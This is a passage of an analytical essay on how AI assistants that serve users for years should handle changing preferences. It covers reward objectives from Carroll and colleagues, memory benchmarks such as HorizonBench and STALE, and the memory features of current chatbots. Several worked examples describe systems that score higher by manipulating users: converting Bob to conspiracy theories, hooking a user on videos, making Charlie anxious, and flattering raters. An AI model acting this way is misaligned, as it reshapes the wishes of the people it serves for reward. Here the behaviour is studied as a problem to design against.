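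They differ more over how much reflection an earlier decision requires. Dworkin thinks autonomy also protects capricious and inconsistent choices, so a hasty directive counts if the person was competent when making it. Some lawmakers require more for psychiatric directives. Gergel and colleagues mention that Louisiana requires a clinician to certify that a person making a mental health directive has the capacity to do so, but has no such rule for directives about physical illness. This difference is hard to justify, since people with bipolar disorder tend to understand their condition well between episodes.

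People who sign directives about treatment during mania often have better foresight than people who sign dementia directives. Someone who has been through several manic episodes knows what they are like and how she felt afterwards about her treatment, whereas nobody who signs a dementia directive has had dementia and recovered. If a woman refuses treatment in a dementia directive because she expects to be miserable, and she turns out to be as happy as Margo, her decision rested on a mistake and doctors have less reason to follow it. If she refused because she thought such dependence degrading, however pleasant it might be, her happiness doesn't undermine her reason. As with Parfit's conditional desires, we need to know what she would have said when she signed about the possibility of being happy with dementia.

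Whether an earlier wish binds can also depend on other people's interests. A man who has promised to pay his daughter's university fees may lose all interest in her education once she has enrolled. Though he is competent and may have thought about it carefully, he can't release himself from the promise, because she has relied on it. His old wish to pay has no authority of its own here, since he would owe her the fees even if he had never wanted to pay them.

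## Which of a user's preferences should a long-serving system aim at?

An AI assistant that serves someone for years will sometimes have to choose between what they want now and what they said they wanted earlier. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse if she ever requests unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. Her first request was meant to bind her later self, which gives the assistant a special reason to hesitate. But it would face a similar choice if she had only mentioned, a year earlier, that she wanted to eat well.

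### What goes wrong with a fixed record

The simplest policy is to record what the user wants and keep to that record. *HorizonBench* (2026) points out that people's preferences change over months of conversation with an assistant, while models and benchmarks commonly treat them as fixed traits. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) analysed 1,554 cases in which a user engaged with one category of content over a sustained period. In 77 per cent of them the user kept coming back, and in 13 per cent the interest faded. Someone who stops engaging with a subject may still care about it, so these figures don't show how many preferences people gave up. But if even half of the faded interests had gone, about one in fifteen entries in a fixed record would be out of date.

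A stale record may also hold the user back. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero simulate a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each assistant keeps a model M of its user's values V and updates it at every step:

new M = (1 − λ) · old M + λ · V

The number λ sets how quickly the assistant learns. If λ is 0.1 and a user's values change suddenly, the old values still make up nearly half of the record after seven updates. The assistant also pulls the user's values towards the record, so a user who is changing their mind has to work against their own assistant. The simulated users rely on an assistant more when its record matches their values. A user and an assistant can therefore keep agreeing after the user's circumstances have changed, which Tomašev and colleagues call a "trust trap". They conclude that an assistant that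 adapts is probably better than one that sticks to a static record.

That conclusion is partly built into the model, which assumes that each environment has a best set of values and that people do worse the further their values are from it. The simulation also assumes the pull towards the record instead of measuring it in real people. But it shows how a record meant only to describe someone could also shape them.

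The updating formula also discounts old preferences, since each reading counts 1 − λ times as much as the one after it. This is a sensible way to estimate what someone wants now from patchy data, but it doesn't show that their old wishes deserve that weight for their own sake. Even a system that updates its record perfectly still needs a rule for conflicts between this year's wishes and last year's or next year's.

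### A model in which the user can change

Carroll and colleagues gave this problem a mathematical form. Engineers often describe a system that makes a series of decisions as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a rule giving the chance of each next state after each action, and a reward function that scores every step. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. In the usual version, the reward function never changes.

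Their *dynamic reward* version adds a set of "cognitive states" that the user might be in, each with its own reward function. After each action, the transition rule gives the chances of the user's next cognitive state as well as the world's next state. The system's choices can therefore change how the user will judge its later choices. Preference influence is a change in what a user wants that the system serving them has caused. Carroll and colleagues measure it against what the user would have come to want if the system had done nothing.

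Each reward function scores every possible step, including those that occur when the user is in a different cognitive state. Someone can therefore have a view now about what should happen to them in three years, even if they will disagree with it by then. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to all the reward functions a user might come to have. The mathematics then doesn't determine what the system should do until somebody decides which reward functions count.

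A user's cognitive state includes anything that affects their judgements, such as beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues prefer not to call hunger or a false belief a change of preference, but they doubt that methods for learning preferences from behaviour can reliably tell the difference. A system using such methods might treat Brandt's diner, who is full after eating steak, as someone with new values.

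### Three years of running and piano

Suppose a system plans a user's free time for three years. Each year it can arrange either running or piano lessons. The user's tastes will change as follows, whatever the system does. Each year's ratings show how the user feels that year about the activities in all three years.

| Ratings given in | Running | Piano |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Year 2 | 4 | 6 |
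| Year 3 | 1 | 9 |

If only the initial ratings count, the system should arrange running in all three years, for a score of 3 × 8, or 24. If only the final ratings count, it should arrange piano in all three, for 3 × 9, or 27. If we judge each year by that year's own ratings, the best plan is running in the first year and piano in the other two, which scores 8 + 6 + 9, or 23. If we add up all three sets of ratings for every year, piano gets 17 a year and running 13, so piano in all three years is best, with a total of 51 compared with 39 for running.

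All four rules match ideas that Brandt considered. Using the initial ratings is his procedure (d) applied at the time of the decision, and same-year scoring is (d) applied at the time of the event. Using the final ratings corresponds to asking what someone would prefer looking back at the end of life. Adding up all three sets is his procedure (b), which counts every desire from the decision onwards. This would also be (a), the whole-life sum, if the user had no relevant wishes before the first year or after the third. Under (c), which counts desires from the event onwards, all three sets of ratings apply to the first year's activity but only the last set applies to the third year's. Piano throughout wins under (c) too, by 41 to 19.

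Same-year scoring gives the plan that most people would probably choose. The other rules that take later years into account would all have a keen runner give up running at once for an instrument they don't yet like. But same-year scoring seems right here partly because the system can't affect the ratings in this example.

### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give such a system. Let r(k, t) be the score of what happens at time t, judged by the user's preferences at time k. The plan runs from time 0 to time H, and each Σ sums over the steps in between. Because the future is uncertain, the system maximises the expected value of the sum under each objective.

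| Objective | What the system maximises | Closest idea in Brandt |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r(t, t) | (d), at the event |
| Final reward | Σ r(H, t) | Looking back from the end |
| Initial reward | Σ r(0, t) | (d), at the decision |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ n(t, t), where n uses the preferences the user would have had at t if the system had done nothing | The desires a person would have had otherwise |
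| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r(t, t), but only with policies that leave the natural development of preferences unchanged | None |
| Myopic reward | r(t, t) for the current step alone | None |
| Privileged reward | Σ r(p, t), where p is one set of preferences the designer has chosen as correct | "Ideal" desires |
| ParetoUD | No single sum. For every k, Σ r(k, t) must be at least as high as if the system did nothing, and no other such policy may be better for one k without being worse for another | None |

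None of the eight objectives adds up several sets of preferences for the same step, so Brandt's (a), (b) and (c) have no counterpart among them. Brandt had little need for the objectives that restrict influence, because he set aside acts that change desires. In his morphine example, he favoured judging the act by the desires it would produce, as the real-time objective does. The natural shifts objective instead uses the desires the person would have had otherwise.

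In the running and piano example, where the system can't affect the user's tastes, the real-time, natural shifts, constrained and myopic objectives all lead to the same plan. They lead to different plans only when the system can influence what the user likes.

Existing systems use something close to several of these objectives, though their developers usually didn't choose them by considering which preferences should count. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time are close to the real-time objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Chatbot developers commonly train on the judgements of people who compare finished answers. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles the final objective, because the answer may already have influenced the person judging it. A developer who learned a user's preferences once and then trained a system to satisfy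 them over long conversations would be using the initial objective.

### How a system can gain by changing the user

Suppose the system in the example can also offer short videos. In the first year the user rates them at 4, well below running. But a year of watching them would make the user rate videos at 10 and lose interest in everything else. Three years of videos would then score 4 + 10 + 10, or 24, under same-year scoring. Running and then piano scores only 23, so the system scores higher by replacing the user's tastes than by serving them. By the user's first-year ratings, however, three years of videos are worth only 12, while three years of running are worth 24.

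The system could even raise the score without changing the activities. If it persuaded the user to rate everything one point higher in the second and third years, the original plan would score 25 instead of 23. The score would rise because the user had become easier to please, even though the running and the piano lessons were no better.

Carroll and colleagues make the same point with Bob, whose recommender system can either leave him alone or show him conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob scores each step of being left alone at 10 and each step of conspiracy material at −100. Once the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he scores each further step of the material at 100. Over three steps, leaving him alone totals 30, while influencing him totals −100 + 100 + 100, or 100. A system that maximizes the real-time objective will therefore convert him if it plans over three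 or more steps.

They also prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and a change that the user can't reverse. A system that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will bring the change about if the user's average long-run score could be higher after it than it could ever be without it. Influencing the user lowers the reward only once, but the gain continues for as long as the user keeps the new preferences, so this is a particular worry for systems that serve people for years.

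The final objective gives even less protection, since it ignores what the user thinks before the end. It would score the three years of videos at 30 and piano at 27. This objective may also help explain why chatbots flatter people. If a chatbot's reward depends on how someone rates a finished answer, it can raise the reward by improving the answer or by winning over the rater.

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, expect users and systems to shape each other more when users feel they have a relationship with the system. They add that researchers have done surprisingly little empirical work on how people's preferences drift through such contact. Influence can also be welcome. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment, in effect the reverse of Bob's case, in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy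 theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effects lasted at least two months.

### Why early preferences are no safeguard

Counting only the preferences a user started with has two drawbacks. In the running and piano example, the user spends the third year on an activity they rate at 1. Carroll and colleagues show that this objective can also reward a system for influencing the user's preferences, even though the changed preferences don't count.

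A system can influence a user by stopping him from changing. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, a system with the initial objective would try to keep him one, and to win him back if he lost interest. Asking him again from time to time might not help, since a system that had succeeded in keeping him as he was would get the same answer each time.

They give a less dramatic example from a cooking game in which a person and a robot make soup together. Players come to enjoy whichever job they do. Suppose a player at first only likes delivering finished soups, but is about to put an onion in a pot because it is on the way. This would make the player like handling onions a little and like deliveries less. A robot that serves the player's initial preferences should therefore block the path to the pot. Under the real-time objective, it would instead block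 the plates, because a soup needs three onions but only one delivery, so a player who enjoys handling onions can score more.

The initial objective can also push people away from the preferences it is meant to serve. Carroll and colleagues adapt a story of Parfit's about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could encourage him to. Once he lived as a poet, he would hate it, and would score each further step at −10. The initial objective has the assistant make him a poet and keep him one. The natural shifts objective does the same, because without the assistant Derek would have gone on wanting to write. Few people would want an assistant that kept them in a career they had come to hate, although some desire theorists might say that this gives Derek what he wanted, since his ambition was explicitly unconditional.

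### Objectives that limit influence

Designers could instead give the system a myopic objective, so that it considers only the current step. It then can't plan to benefit from what a user will want later, but it can still change the user by accident. Carroll and colleagues describe a news service whose readers enjoy clickbait at first and then become disillusioned. A myopic system serves the clickbait, while one that plans further ahead would predict the lasting loss and avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning periods.

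The constrained objective rules out influence directly, by allowing only policies under which the user's preferences develop as they would have done anyway. Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policy under each objective for five small examples, and in all five the constrained system does nothing or keeps to the default. The constraint also rules out help that people want, such as music lessons that change a pupil's tastes.

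Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows influence if it is "unambiguously desirable", meaning that the system's policy must be at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the user might come to have. They compare this to Pettigrew's test for nudges, under which people should agree both before and after a nudge that it is beneficial. Sen's dominance ranking is similar.

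Under ParetoUD, a preference the user has since given up can rule out a plan. Suppose that without the system the user in the example would go on running for all three years, because they have joined a club and wouldn't look for a piano teacher on their own. By the first year's ratings, each year of piano would lower the total by 6. ParetoUD therefore rejects any plan made at the start that includes piano lessons, even if the lessons come only in the third year, when the user would rate piano at 9 and running at 1. The system could suggest piano if it made a new plan in the third year and counted only the preferences the user might have from then on. But that would require a reason to ignore the earlier preferences, and ParetoUD was supposed to avoid the need for one.

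ParetoUD can also be too permissive. In another of the five examples, Charlie drinks less water than he would like, and an assistant can get him to drink more by making him anxious about dehydration. The rule allows this. Charlie's score includes a penalty for anxiety, but the rule has each version of him judge both policies. The anxious Charlie is equally anxious whichever policy he judges, so the penalty cancels out and the rule never counts the harm of making him anxious.

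The remaining possibility is to choose one set of preferences as correct. If a designer knew that Bob's natural state was the one to trust, a system with the privileged objective would leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues show how hard it is to make that choice by formula with the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An app can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but once she is energetic, she wants the app to nudge her even when she is tired. The numbers are the same as in Bob's case. Many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories, but any rule based only on the scores and how they change must treat the two cases alike.

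This is a strong argument against looking for one formula that works everywhere. One could object that the description leaves out what makes the cases different, such as the fact that Bob comes to believe something false. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description could include such facts, but doubt that designers could specify every relevant one in advance for a system that deals with all parts of someone's life.

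### Are the scores comparable?

A defender of the real-time objective might reply that if Bob hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should have scored it far below −100, low enough that the system would not convert him. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to protect his new interests, and the original Bob could lower his again, without end. Adding the scores is meaningful only if there is a common scale for both states, which Brandt's desire theorist also needed.

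Multiplying scores instead of adding them avoids part of this difficulty. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) is mainly about groups, such as five friends whose assistant books their dinners. It suggests treating each friend at each time as a separate individual and multiplying all the scores, which favours plans that leave no individual with a very low score.

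We can adapt this to the running and piano example by using each year's ratings to calculate a total for the whole plan, then multiplying the three totals. Piano throughout gets totals of 6, 18 and 27, and a product of 2,916. One year of running and two of piano gets 12, 16 and 19, and a product of 3,648, which is the highest available. If the user's first-year ratings were all ten times larger, both products would be ten times larger and the same plan would win. But the product would also be 3,648 if the year of running came last, when the user rates it at 1. The method takes each year's preferences into account, but it doesn't ensure that the plan satisfies them while the user has them.

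### Helping a person without adding up their years

Perhaps a good assistant shouldn't maximise any of these totals. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. They allow that a change in preferences is easy to handle when it happens only because the user has learned more, since the system can then aim at what the user would want if well informed. But people's values also drift, or change through deliberate effort, and then the later preferences needn't be better informed than the earlier ones.

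Pettigrew proposed giving weights to a person's past, present and future selves. Tan and colleagues doubt this approach because it is hard to say what the weights should be, and because treating someone as a series of time-slices ignores the practical unity that makes them one person. They don't develop the second point at length, but the running and piano example shows why it matters. If the three sets of ratings belonged to three people, the pianist would have no right to tell the runner to give way, but a single person can do something similar by looking back at their running, deciding that it was mostly a way of getting out of the house, and no longer treating it as a claim on their time. A sum of ratings doesn't take into account the user's own view of how their years fit together.

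This doesn't refute every kind of weighting, because Pettigrew's weights are supposed to be the person's own. It is a more serious problem for a system that chooses the weights on the user's behalf.

Tan and colleagues propose that designers aim at the "normative ideal" of an assistant, meaning the standards we would expect a good assistant to meet. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user wants, or that what they want in one setting carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps the user understand the options and doesn't pretend to know which is best. It pays attention to the values behind a request, and lets those values change without manipulating or restricting the user. Tan and colleagues point out that developers already do something similar. People who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, and don't report what they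 want in their own lives. Developers could train assistants on people's judgements about good assistance in the same way.

In the second year of the example, an assistant of this kind would not need the totals of 51 and 39. It might notice that the user has started to talk about music, ask whether they still want to train for a race, and help them try a few piano lessons. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) suggests building in regular prompts that ask whether stored information still reflects the goals the user wants the system to prioritise.

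This is closer to how we help friends than any of the eight objectives is. It works well when the user is available to answer, but less well when the system has to commit in advance. If the running club offers a cheap three-year membership and the offer ends today, a good assistant can explain that tastes change, but somebody still has to decide how much next year's tastes should count.

The proposal also leaves open which changes an assistant may encourage. Tan and colleagues want it to support "normatively acceptable" ways of changing one's values, and they think society will have to work out the standards collectively. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly concludes that a system must identify why someone's moral judgements changed before deciding whether to follow them. It seems better to argue openly about which changes are acceptable than to build an answer into a scoring rule without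 noticing.

### Setting limits on how preferences form

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) try to make some of those standards precise. They think influence is unavoidable because people form preferences partly by using things, including the tools meant to find out what they want. In one well-known experiment, people were more likely to favour a medical treatment when they read its survival rate than when they read its death rate, though the odds were identical. An assistant may likewise get a different answer if it asks "do you still want to be a doctor?" than if it asks "shall I stop looking for courses?"

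In their model, as in that of Carroll and colleagues, the user's preferences change along with the world, but they divide those preferences into layers. Short-term wants are one layer and practical goals another, and above these are a person's long-term commitments and most general values. They also represent the user's beliefs separately, as well as the way the system presents its options. The system tries to improve the user's well-being, which it can only estimate, and it may use only policies that satisfy certain constraints:

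- *Inner coherence.* The total conflict between the layers over time, Σ γ^t · D(t), must stay below a limit. D(t) measures how far the layers disagree at time t, and γ can give less weight to distant conflict.
- *Reflective endorsement.* Looking back with the preferences they have at the end, the user must not be too dissatisfied with how things went.
- *Bounded influence.* The distance between the user's expected preferences and those they would have had under some baseline policy must stay below one limit at each step and another in total.
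- *Epistemic integrity.* The system must not be expected to increase the user's factual errors on matters that affect what they want.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty.* The less sure the system is about what the user wants, the more it should keep their options open.

These constraints deal with several of the cases above. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist would increase his factual errors. The short videos might push the user's tastes past the limit on influence. And if the assistant is unsure whether the user will keep running, keeping options open is a reason to pay for one year's membership rather than three.

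Kanwal and Tran intend this partly as an improvement on ParetoUD, which they think would often recommend doing nothing. They slightly overstate the problem, since ParetoUD chooses an option better than inaction when every set of preferences allows one. But in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues worked through, no such option existed.

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final objective. A user whom the system has won over will be satisfied when they look back, so the more a system changes someone, the easier this constraint is to meet. The limit on influence is there to prevent that, so much depends on how we set it. A limit on the speed of change could also block good help. Suppose a user tells their assistant that they want to be a doctor because they enjoy long conversations with people, and the assistant accurately describes how little time many doctors have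 for each patient. The user might lose the ambition within an hour. The assistant would have caused a large and sudden change, but it would be wrong to hide the facts to slow that change down.

One could avoid this by choosing a baseline in which the user hears the truth from someone else. Kanwal and Tran allow the baseline to vary, and suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor. They also admit that comparing a system against no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. They leave others to choose the limits, the baseline and the measure of conflict, and say these choices depend partly on values. A designer who adopted their framework would still have to decide how much an assistant may change a person who trusts it.

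## How can a system tell that a user has changed their mind?

Heathwood points out that a past desire can still be evidence of what a person wants now, even if fulfilling it adds nothing to their welfare. An AI assistant depends on such evidence because nearly everything in its record of a user is something the user said or did a while ago. It therefore has to notice when an old preference no longer indicates what the user wants.

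Suppose the record shows that a user prefers running over going to the gym, and the user then books a gym session. They may have pressed the wrong button, or it may be raining. They may still want to stay fit but have learned that running is damaging their knee. They may have lost interest in running. Or they may have booked the session because the assistant had been recommending gyms for weeks. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) adds the possibility that a preference holds only in some settings. Someone who wants short answers before a team meeting may still want long ones when reviewing a design.

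The right response depends on why the user made the booking, which the assistant can't tell from the booking alone. The assistant should ignore a slip, and go along with a passing mood without altering the record. If the user has a bad knee, it should keep fitness as the goal and change only the type of exercise. It should replace the entry only if the user has really stopped preferring running.

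### How much does one choice prove?

Bayes' theorem shows how strongly a single choice should suggest to the assistant that a user has changed their mind, given how common such changes are and how often people act out of character. To estimate how common they are, *HorizonBench* surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants described a new experience they were planning and rated six preferences that it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5 per cent of the 470 events that went ahead and had complete ratings, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. On average 2.6 ratings moved in those cases, so the chance that any one preference changed this much was about 0.175 × 2.6/6, or 8 per cent. This is only a rough guide, since most participants worked in data annotation or AI training.

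Suppose the user has just started a new job, and the assistant takes 8 per cent as the chance that they now prefer the gym. Suppose also that people choose against their own preference 13 per cent of the time. After one gym booking, the chance that the preference has changed is

(0.08 × 0.87) / (0.08 × 0.87 + 0.92 × 0.13) = 0.37

The table extends the calculation to other observations.

| What the assistant observes after the new job | Chance that the preference has changed |
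|---|---|
| No booking yet | 8% |
| One gym booking | 37% |
| Two independent bookings | 80% |
| Three independent bookings | 96% |
| One booking that the assistant suggested | 14% |
| The user says they have gone off running | 81% |

The last two rows need further assumptions. For the suggested booking, users who still prefer running accept it half the time, and users who have changed their minds accept it 90 per cent of the time. For the statement, half of the users who have changed their minds say so, and one in a hundred of those who haven't say they have, as a joke or in a bad moment.

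A single choice that contradicts a user's recorded preference shouldn't overturn it, but a few independent ones should. Three gym bookings in one wet week may all be due to the rain, in which case they are little more evidence than one. The assistant's own suggestions also weaken the evidence a great deal. An assistant that recommends gyms, records the bookings and then recommends more gyms could assign high confidence to a change that it caused or that never happened. Bookings the user makes on days when the assistant has suggested nothing are better evidence.

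### An experiment on unstable judgements

The 13 per cent comes from the middle of the range in *Moral Change or Noise?*, a study of how often people give different answers to the same moral question. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney, given eight features of each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of child dependents, life years to be gained and past violent crimes. They made 60 such choices per session, in up to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them.

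Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 of those completed all five. When a comparison was repeated, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average. They were more consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient than when four favoured each. People who took more features into account were less consistent, as were people who took longer to answer, though to a smaller extent.

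The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to see whether the person's way of deciding had changed. Models from sessions further apart tended to agree slightly less (correlation −0.12). The researchers then divided participants by whether their answers and their models were more or less stable than the median. A neural network trained on a person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were less stable on both measures than for the 147 who were more stable on both. With a GPT-2 language model trained on everyone's choices, the gap was 5 points.

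Part of that gap is unsurprising, since nobody can predict a random answer. The results over time are better evidence that something had changed. When the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors for the least stable group increased with the number of questions since training. This held for models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, and the trend for the second narrowly missed statistical significance. If these people had only been answering at random around a fixed view, the model should have been wrong about equally often throughout. But growing boredom could produce the same trend.

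The researchers think an AI system should follow changes in preference that come from reflection, greater experience of the problem or new values, and should ignore those that come from fatigue or lapses of attention. They admit that people's choices alone often don't show why their preferences changed. Many of the more stable participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case a system should trust their early answers, or they may have worked out what they cared about, in which case it should trust their later ones. The researchers recommend asking people for their reasons. The study lasted days, and its participants had no real patients to choose between, so it is better evidence about noise than about how people's values change over years.

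### Do assistants use the newer preference?

*BeliefShift* (2026) points out that older tests of assistants' memory mostly check whether an assistant can recall what a user said. Several newer benchmarks include preferences that change. In *HorizonBench*, language models write six months of conversation for each of 360 imaginary users, about a 400-page book's worth of text per user. In one example, a user likes her assistant to discuss philosophy by asking questions, as Socrates did. After becoming a chief executive, she wants direct advice, but never says so. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model under test has to pick the best of five replies, one of which fits her old preference.

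The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 per cent of the 4,245 questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing, which is possible because the designers kept only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the history. All 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average difference was small (25.1 against 27.9 per cent). When models answered wrongly, they chose the outdated reply 29.2 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected if errors were spread evenly. Outdated preferences therefore explain only a small part of the poor scores.

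A smaller test of two newer models gives clearer evidence that they fail to update. On 200 questions about changed preferences, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5 per cent and a version of Google's Gemini 4 scored 63.5 per cent. Giving the models only the relevant conversations didn't help. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change, accuracy rose from 27 to 49 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and from 58 to 69 per cent for Gemini 4. Both models could take account of a change of mind when the user stated it, but they often failed to infer it from the user's circumstances.

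It isn't always clear that the assistants should have inferred the new preference. For 60 of the questions, the researchers showed three people the old preference and the conversation about the life event. At least two picked the intended new preference for 87 per cent of these questions, and all three did for 70 per cent. In the full benchmark, 59 per cent of the questions concern a changed preference, but the survey suggests that a single event rarely changes any particular preference. An assistant that assumed a change after every new job would therefore do better on this test than with real people.

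Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, test 400 cases in which later news undermines an earlier entry without contradicting it. For instance, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg. The researchers ask whether the user still cycles to work, then request a maintenance plan for the bike "since the user rides a bike every day", and finally ask for a commuting plan without mentioning the bike. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the existing systems, with 55.2 per cent overall, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7 per cent. When the old and new information were about the same fact, such as the city the user lived in, Gemini identified the change 92 per cent of the time when asked directly, but rejected only 30 per cent of requests that took the old fact for granted. This matters because people often phrase requests in terms of their old plans out of habit.

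Some of the cases require a bold inference. In one, a user who had settled in Portland finds a bark scorpion in their boot in dry heat, and the correct response treats them as having moved away, though they might be on holiday. The cyclist with the broken leg hasn't necessarily changed their mind. They may still want to ride, and an assistant that deleted "enjoys cycling" would have to learn it again once the leg healed.

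### What current assistants remember

ChatGPT's original memory feature, which OpenAI launched in April 2024, saved only what users told it to remember, according to The Decoder. A year later OpenAI added a background process that drew on past chats automatically. When OpenAI replaced that system in June 2026, it admitted in a statement quoted by Thurrott that the earlier saved memories "often became stale" and could contradict one another.

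According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT continually updates a summary of what seems relevant about the user, drawing on past chats and, on some plans, on files and connected apps. Users can read and correct the summary, or tell ChatGPT that something is out of date. They can also choose "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT less likely to bring a subject up but doesn't delete the source. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it, so removing an old preference completely may require deleting it in several places. Some users can still keep the older list of separate memories, which on some plans has a version history.

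Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that its assistant, Claude, stores memory as separate topics and updates them during a conversation. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude starts the next conversation with the new date. Users can read, edit or delete each topic, or ask Claude to change or forget something. Entries stay in memory even after the user deletes the chat they came from. An older version, which some business customers still have, rewrites a single summary every 24 hours and removes entries when the user deletes the original chat. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics, so it has no record of many convictions that people might most want others to honour later.

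Both companies let users have conversations that are not saved to memory. This protects privacy, but if a user announces a change of mind in one of them, the old preference stays on record.

OpenAI counts staying current as one of three aims for memory, and gives the example of a note about a birthday party "next Saturday" that is out of date by Sunday. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, accuracy over time rose from 52.2 per cent for the 2025 system to 75.1 per cent for the 2026 system, and success at following preferences rose from 55.3 to 71.3 per cent. However, a preference doesn't expire on a known date as a note about a party does. Neither company explains in its help pages how its system decides that a user no longer wants something, or whether each remembered preference is stored with a date.

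### Overwrite, date, fade or ask?

Hossain and colleagues used 480 simulated conversation histories to compare several rules for updating a record. Some histories contained real changes of preference, and others contained sarcasm, typing errors or weak hints that the system should have ignored.

| Rule | Real changes followed | False changes recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on the most recent statements | 85.7% | 41.2% |
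| Replace a contradicted entry but keep the old version | 81.5% | 24.1% |
| Keep a static summary | 62.8% | 25.4% |
| Accept only what arrives directly from the user | 74.1% | 19.6% |
| Let entries fade at different rates, and ask when unsure | 83.5% | 8.9% |

Relying on the latest statement catches the most real changes, but it also turns many sarcastic remarks into preferences. Replacement rules work especially badly when a preference depends on the setting, because the right response was usually to limit the old entry to the setting where it applied. The system of Hossain and colleagues did this 71 per cent of the time, and the replacement rule did it 4 per cent of the time. Most of their system's advantage seems to come from training on labelled examples, because a simpler memory with the same training followed 82.1 per cent of real changes and recorded 12.4 per cent of false ones.

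Keeping every entry with its date avoids losing anything, but somebody still has to decide which entry to use. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, a memory system that could revise its entries. When new evidence undermined an old entry, the system found that entry in 60.5 per cent of cases, but marked only 3.3 per cent of those old entries for updating, so the record kept both old and new. Searching such a record for text that resembles the user's question doesn't solve the problem, because a conversation about a new job may never mention the preference that the job has changed. In one case in *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a memory that maintained a running summary crossed out a user's former liking for spicy food and pork, while one that searched past records had no way to give those old preferences less weight.

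Summaries can lose information too. *HorizonBench* had the two newer models take notes on the relevant conversations, with instructions to record any changed preference, and then answer from the notes. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 27 to 21.5 per cent and Gemini 4's from 58 to 42 per cent.

One remedy is to store each entry with a judgement about whether it still holds. Chao and colleagues built a system that marks old entries as current, outdated, replaced or unknown whenever new evidence arrives. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, it scored 68 per cent on their test, compared with 8.7 per cent for the model alone. Most of the improvement came from recognising outdated entries and rejecting requests that relied on them. On ordinary requests, such as the one for a commuting plan, it still did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system,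 which stores each preference as a belief about the user, together with the evidence for it, where it applies and whether it still holds.

Letting entries fade causes a different error, because the system loses preferences that people still hold but have stopped mentioning. In the system of Hossain and colleagues, confidence in an entry falls by the factor e^(−γt), where t is the number of days since anything last confirmed it. They set γ at 0.01 for lasting values, 0.1 for preferences tied to a project and 0.5 for passing goals, so confidence halves in about 69 days, 7 days and 1.4 days respectively. These rates may suit the few weeks over which they tried the system with real people. After a year without confirmation, though, confidence in even a lasting value would fall below 3 per cent of its starting level. The system would then give almost no weight to a user's vegetarianism if the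 user hadn't discussed food with it that year. Brandt points out that desires can persist for months without entering a person's thoughts, which is a good reason to use much slower rates in a system that serves people for years.

Asking the user is the only one of these rules that obtains new evidence, but it takes up the user's time. Hossain and colleagues prove that a question is worthwhile if the chance that the system's best guess is wrong exceeds the chance of a wrong answer plus the harm of interrupting, measured as a fraction of the harm of a mistake. Suppose an interruption is a tenth as bad as a mistake, and users give a misleading answer 5 per cent of the time. The assistant should then ask when its best guess has more than a 15 per cent chance of being wrong. That chance is 8 per cent before the first gym booking, 37 per cent after it and 4 per cent after the third, so the assistant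 should ask after the first booking, but not before it or after the third. Hossain and colleagues limited their system to about one question in every twelve exchanges. Without questions, the share of real changes it followed fell by 3.6 percentage points.

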